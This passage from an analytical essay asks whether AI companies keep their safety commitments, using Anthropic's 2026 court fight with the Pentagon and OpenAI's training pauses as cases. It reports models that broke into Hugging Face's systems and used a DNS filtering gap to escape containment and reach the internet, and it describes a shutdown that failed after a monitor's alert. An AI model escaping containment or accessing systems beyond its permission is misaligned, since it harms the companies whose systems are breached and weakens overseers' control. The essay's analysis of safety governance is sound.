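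More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic argued that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

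Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the administration had used two laws against it (Developments Today's *A court setback for Washington’s crackdown on a major AI supplier*). In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

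The government's main explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models already in military systems, and argued mostly that it could not trust the company. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and had no good basis for calling it a supply chain risk.

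Lin did not rule that Anthropic was right about weapons or surveillance, and she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and in April Google agreed to supply models for "any lawful government purpose". Anthropic kept its promise about Claude, but that may not have prevented AI from being used for weapons or surveillance.

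The written restrictions caused the dispute. Without them, the department could have used Claude for either purpose without asking, and Anthropic might never have known. The restrictions are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's refusal to give way, because it had agreed to drop most of the others in the same policy. Its leaders evidently cared more about these two. The company told the court that removing them would "contradict our deeply held values", a conviction it would probably have held without the policy.

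Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence in any of these cases that a company will keep a prohibited-use clause even when doing so will hurt it, because Anthropic already knew the threatened penalty when it refused. But the policy withdrawing Anthropic's promise to pause is dated 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. A single case is therefore a poor guide to whether a company generally keeps its promises.

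### OpenAI: two pauses

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The table shows what the company did in 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some uses of frontier models in its research systems | A model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
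| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Both of the above |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | It had put new requirements in place |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
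| 20 September | Stopped one training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| 1 October | Resumed training | It had blocked internet access |

The framework was at least part of the reason for the August slowdown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the restrictions on Astra as an application of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

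OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed to meet the new requirements but continued some of the rest. It could defend this by saying that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical and was already setting stricter controls. When it confirmed the classification, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. An outsider could therefore never have used the framework to show that OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra.

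That rule depends on a model's abilities, so it did not clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and the model involved was not Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week pause as the company's own choice, saying it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards. The company said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach.

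Anthropic, which had also found that its models had breached real systems during testing, made a different choice at about the same time. It argued that its safeguards were sound enough to make a pause unnecessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The comparison is rough because the incidents and models differed. Both companies had published frameworks, but their judgement about their own safeguards seems to have mattered at least as much as what the frameworks said.

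The September pause began when a model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The model was supposed to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

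OpenAI had published a rule for this situation in August. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were "expected to pause the activity". They appear to have missed that deadline for the one run, taking about five times as long. OpenAI then went well beyond the rule by pausing the other runs.

No published commitment seems to have required the wider pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Once that assumption turned out to be false, the safety case no longer held. This is how a safety case should work, and it makes an internal document a plausible cause of the pause. OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, after training had stopped, so they could only describe or justify that decision.

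In both cases, OpenAI was deciding how to continue safely and never publicly questioned whether to continue. It went on to prepare Astra for release and planned to replace the model that had reached the internet with one from a new training run. In Greene and colleagues' terms, even these pauses were a form of "better building".

### Why these cases mislead as a sample

Each of these cases became public for a reason. Smith announced the drones himself, and nine experts resigned in protest. Journalists covered Anthropic's dispute for weeks before the president posted about it. OpenAI chose to disclose a lot, but one of its models had also broken into another company's systems.

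A supplier that refuses to sell to a secret police force has little reason to tell anyone. The buyer will not want publicity, and other customers may not like to see their supplier discussing a sale. When such refusals do become public, it is often by luck. Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which is publicly known partly because Alex Turner mentioned it after resigning over a different deal.

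A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose companies face 100 tests of their promises, keep 90 and break ten. If eight of the broken promises but only nine of the kept ones become public, reporters will know of 17 cases. Companies will have broken their promises in 47% of those cases, compared with 10% of all 100.

The error could also go the other way, because companies can hide broken promises too. Suppose they keep 50 promises and break 50, and reporters again learn of nine kept and eight broken. The public record is the same, but the true figure is 50%. Collecting more cases in the same way would not distinguish the two situations.

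The wording of promises also affects which cases there are to report. Anthropic had named two uses it would not allow, so when the department asked for them, everyone could see what was at stake. A company that promises only to minimise harm can agree to almost any sale without visibly breaking its word. Companies that make vague promises therefore have few scandals, and may look more reliable than companies that make definite promises and sometimes break them.

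Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing a set of proposed sales or launches in advance and finding out what happened to each, including those the company cancelled. They would need access to internal records. Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.
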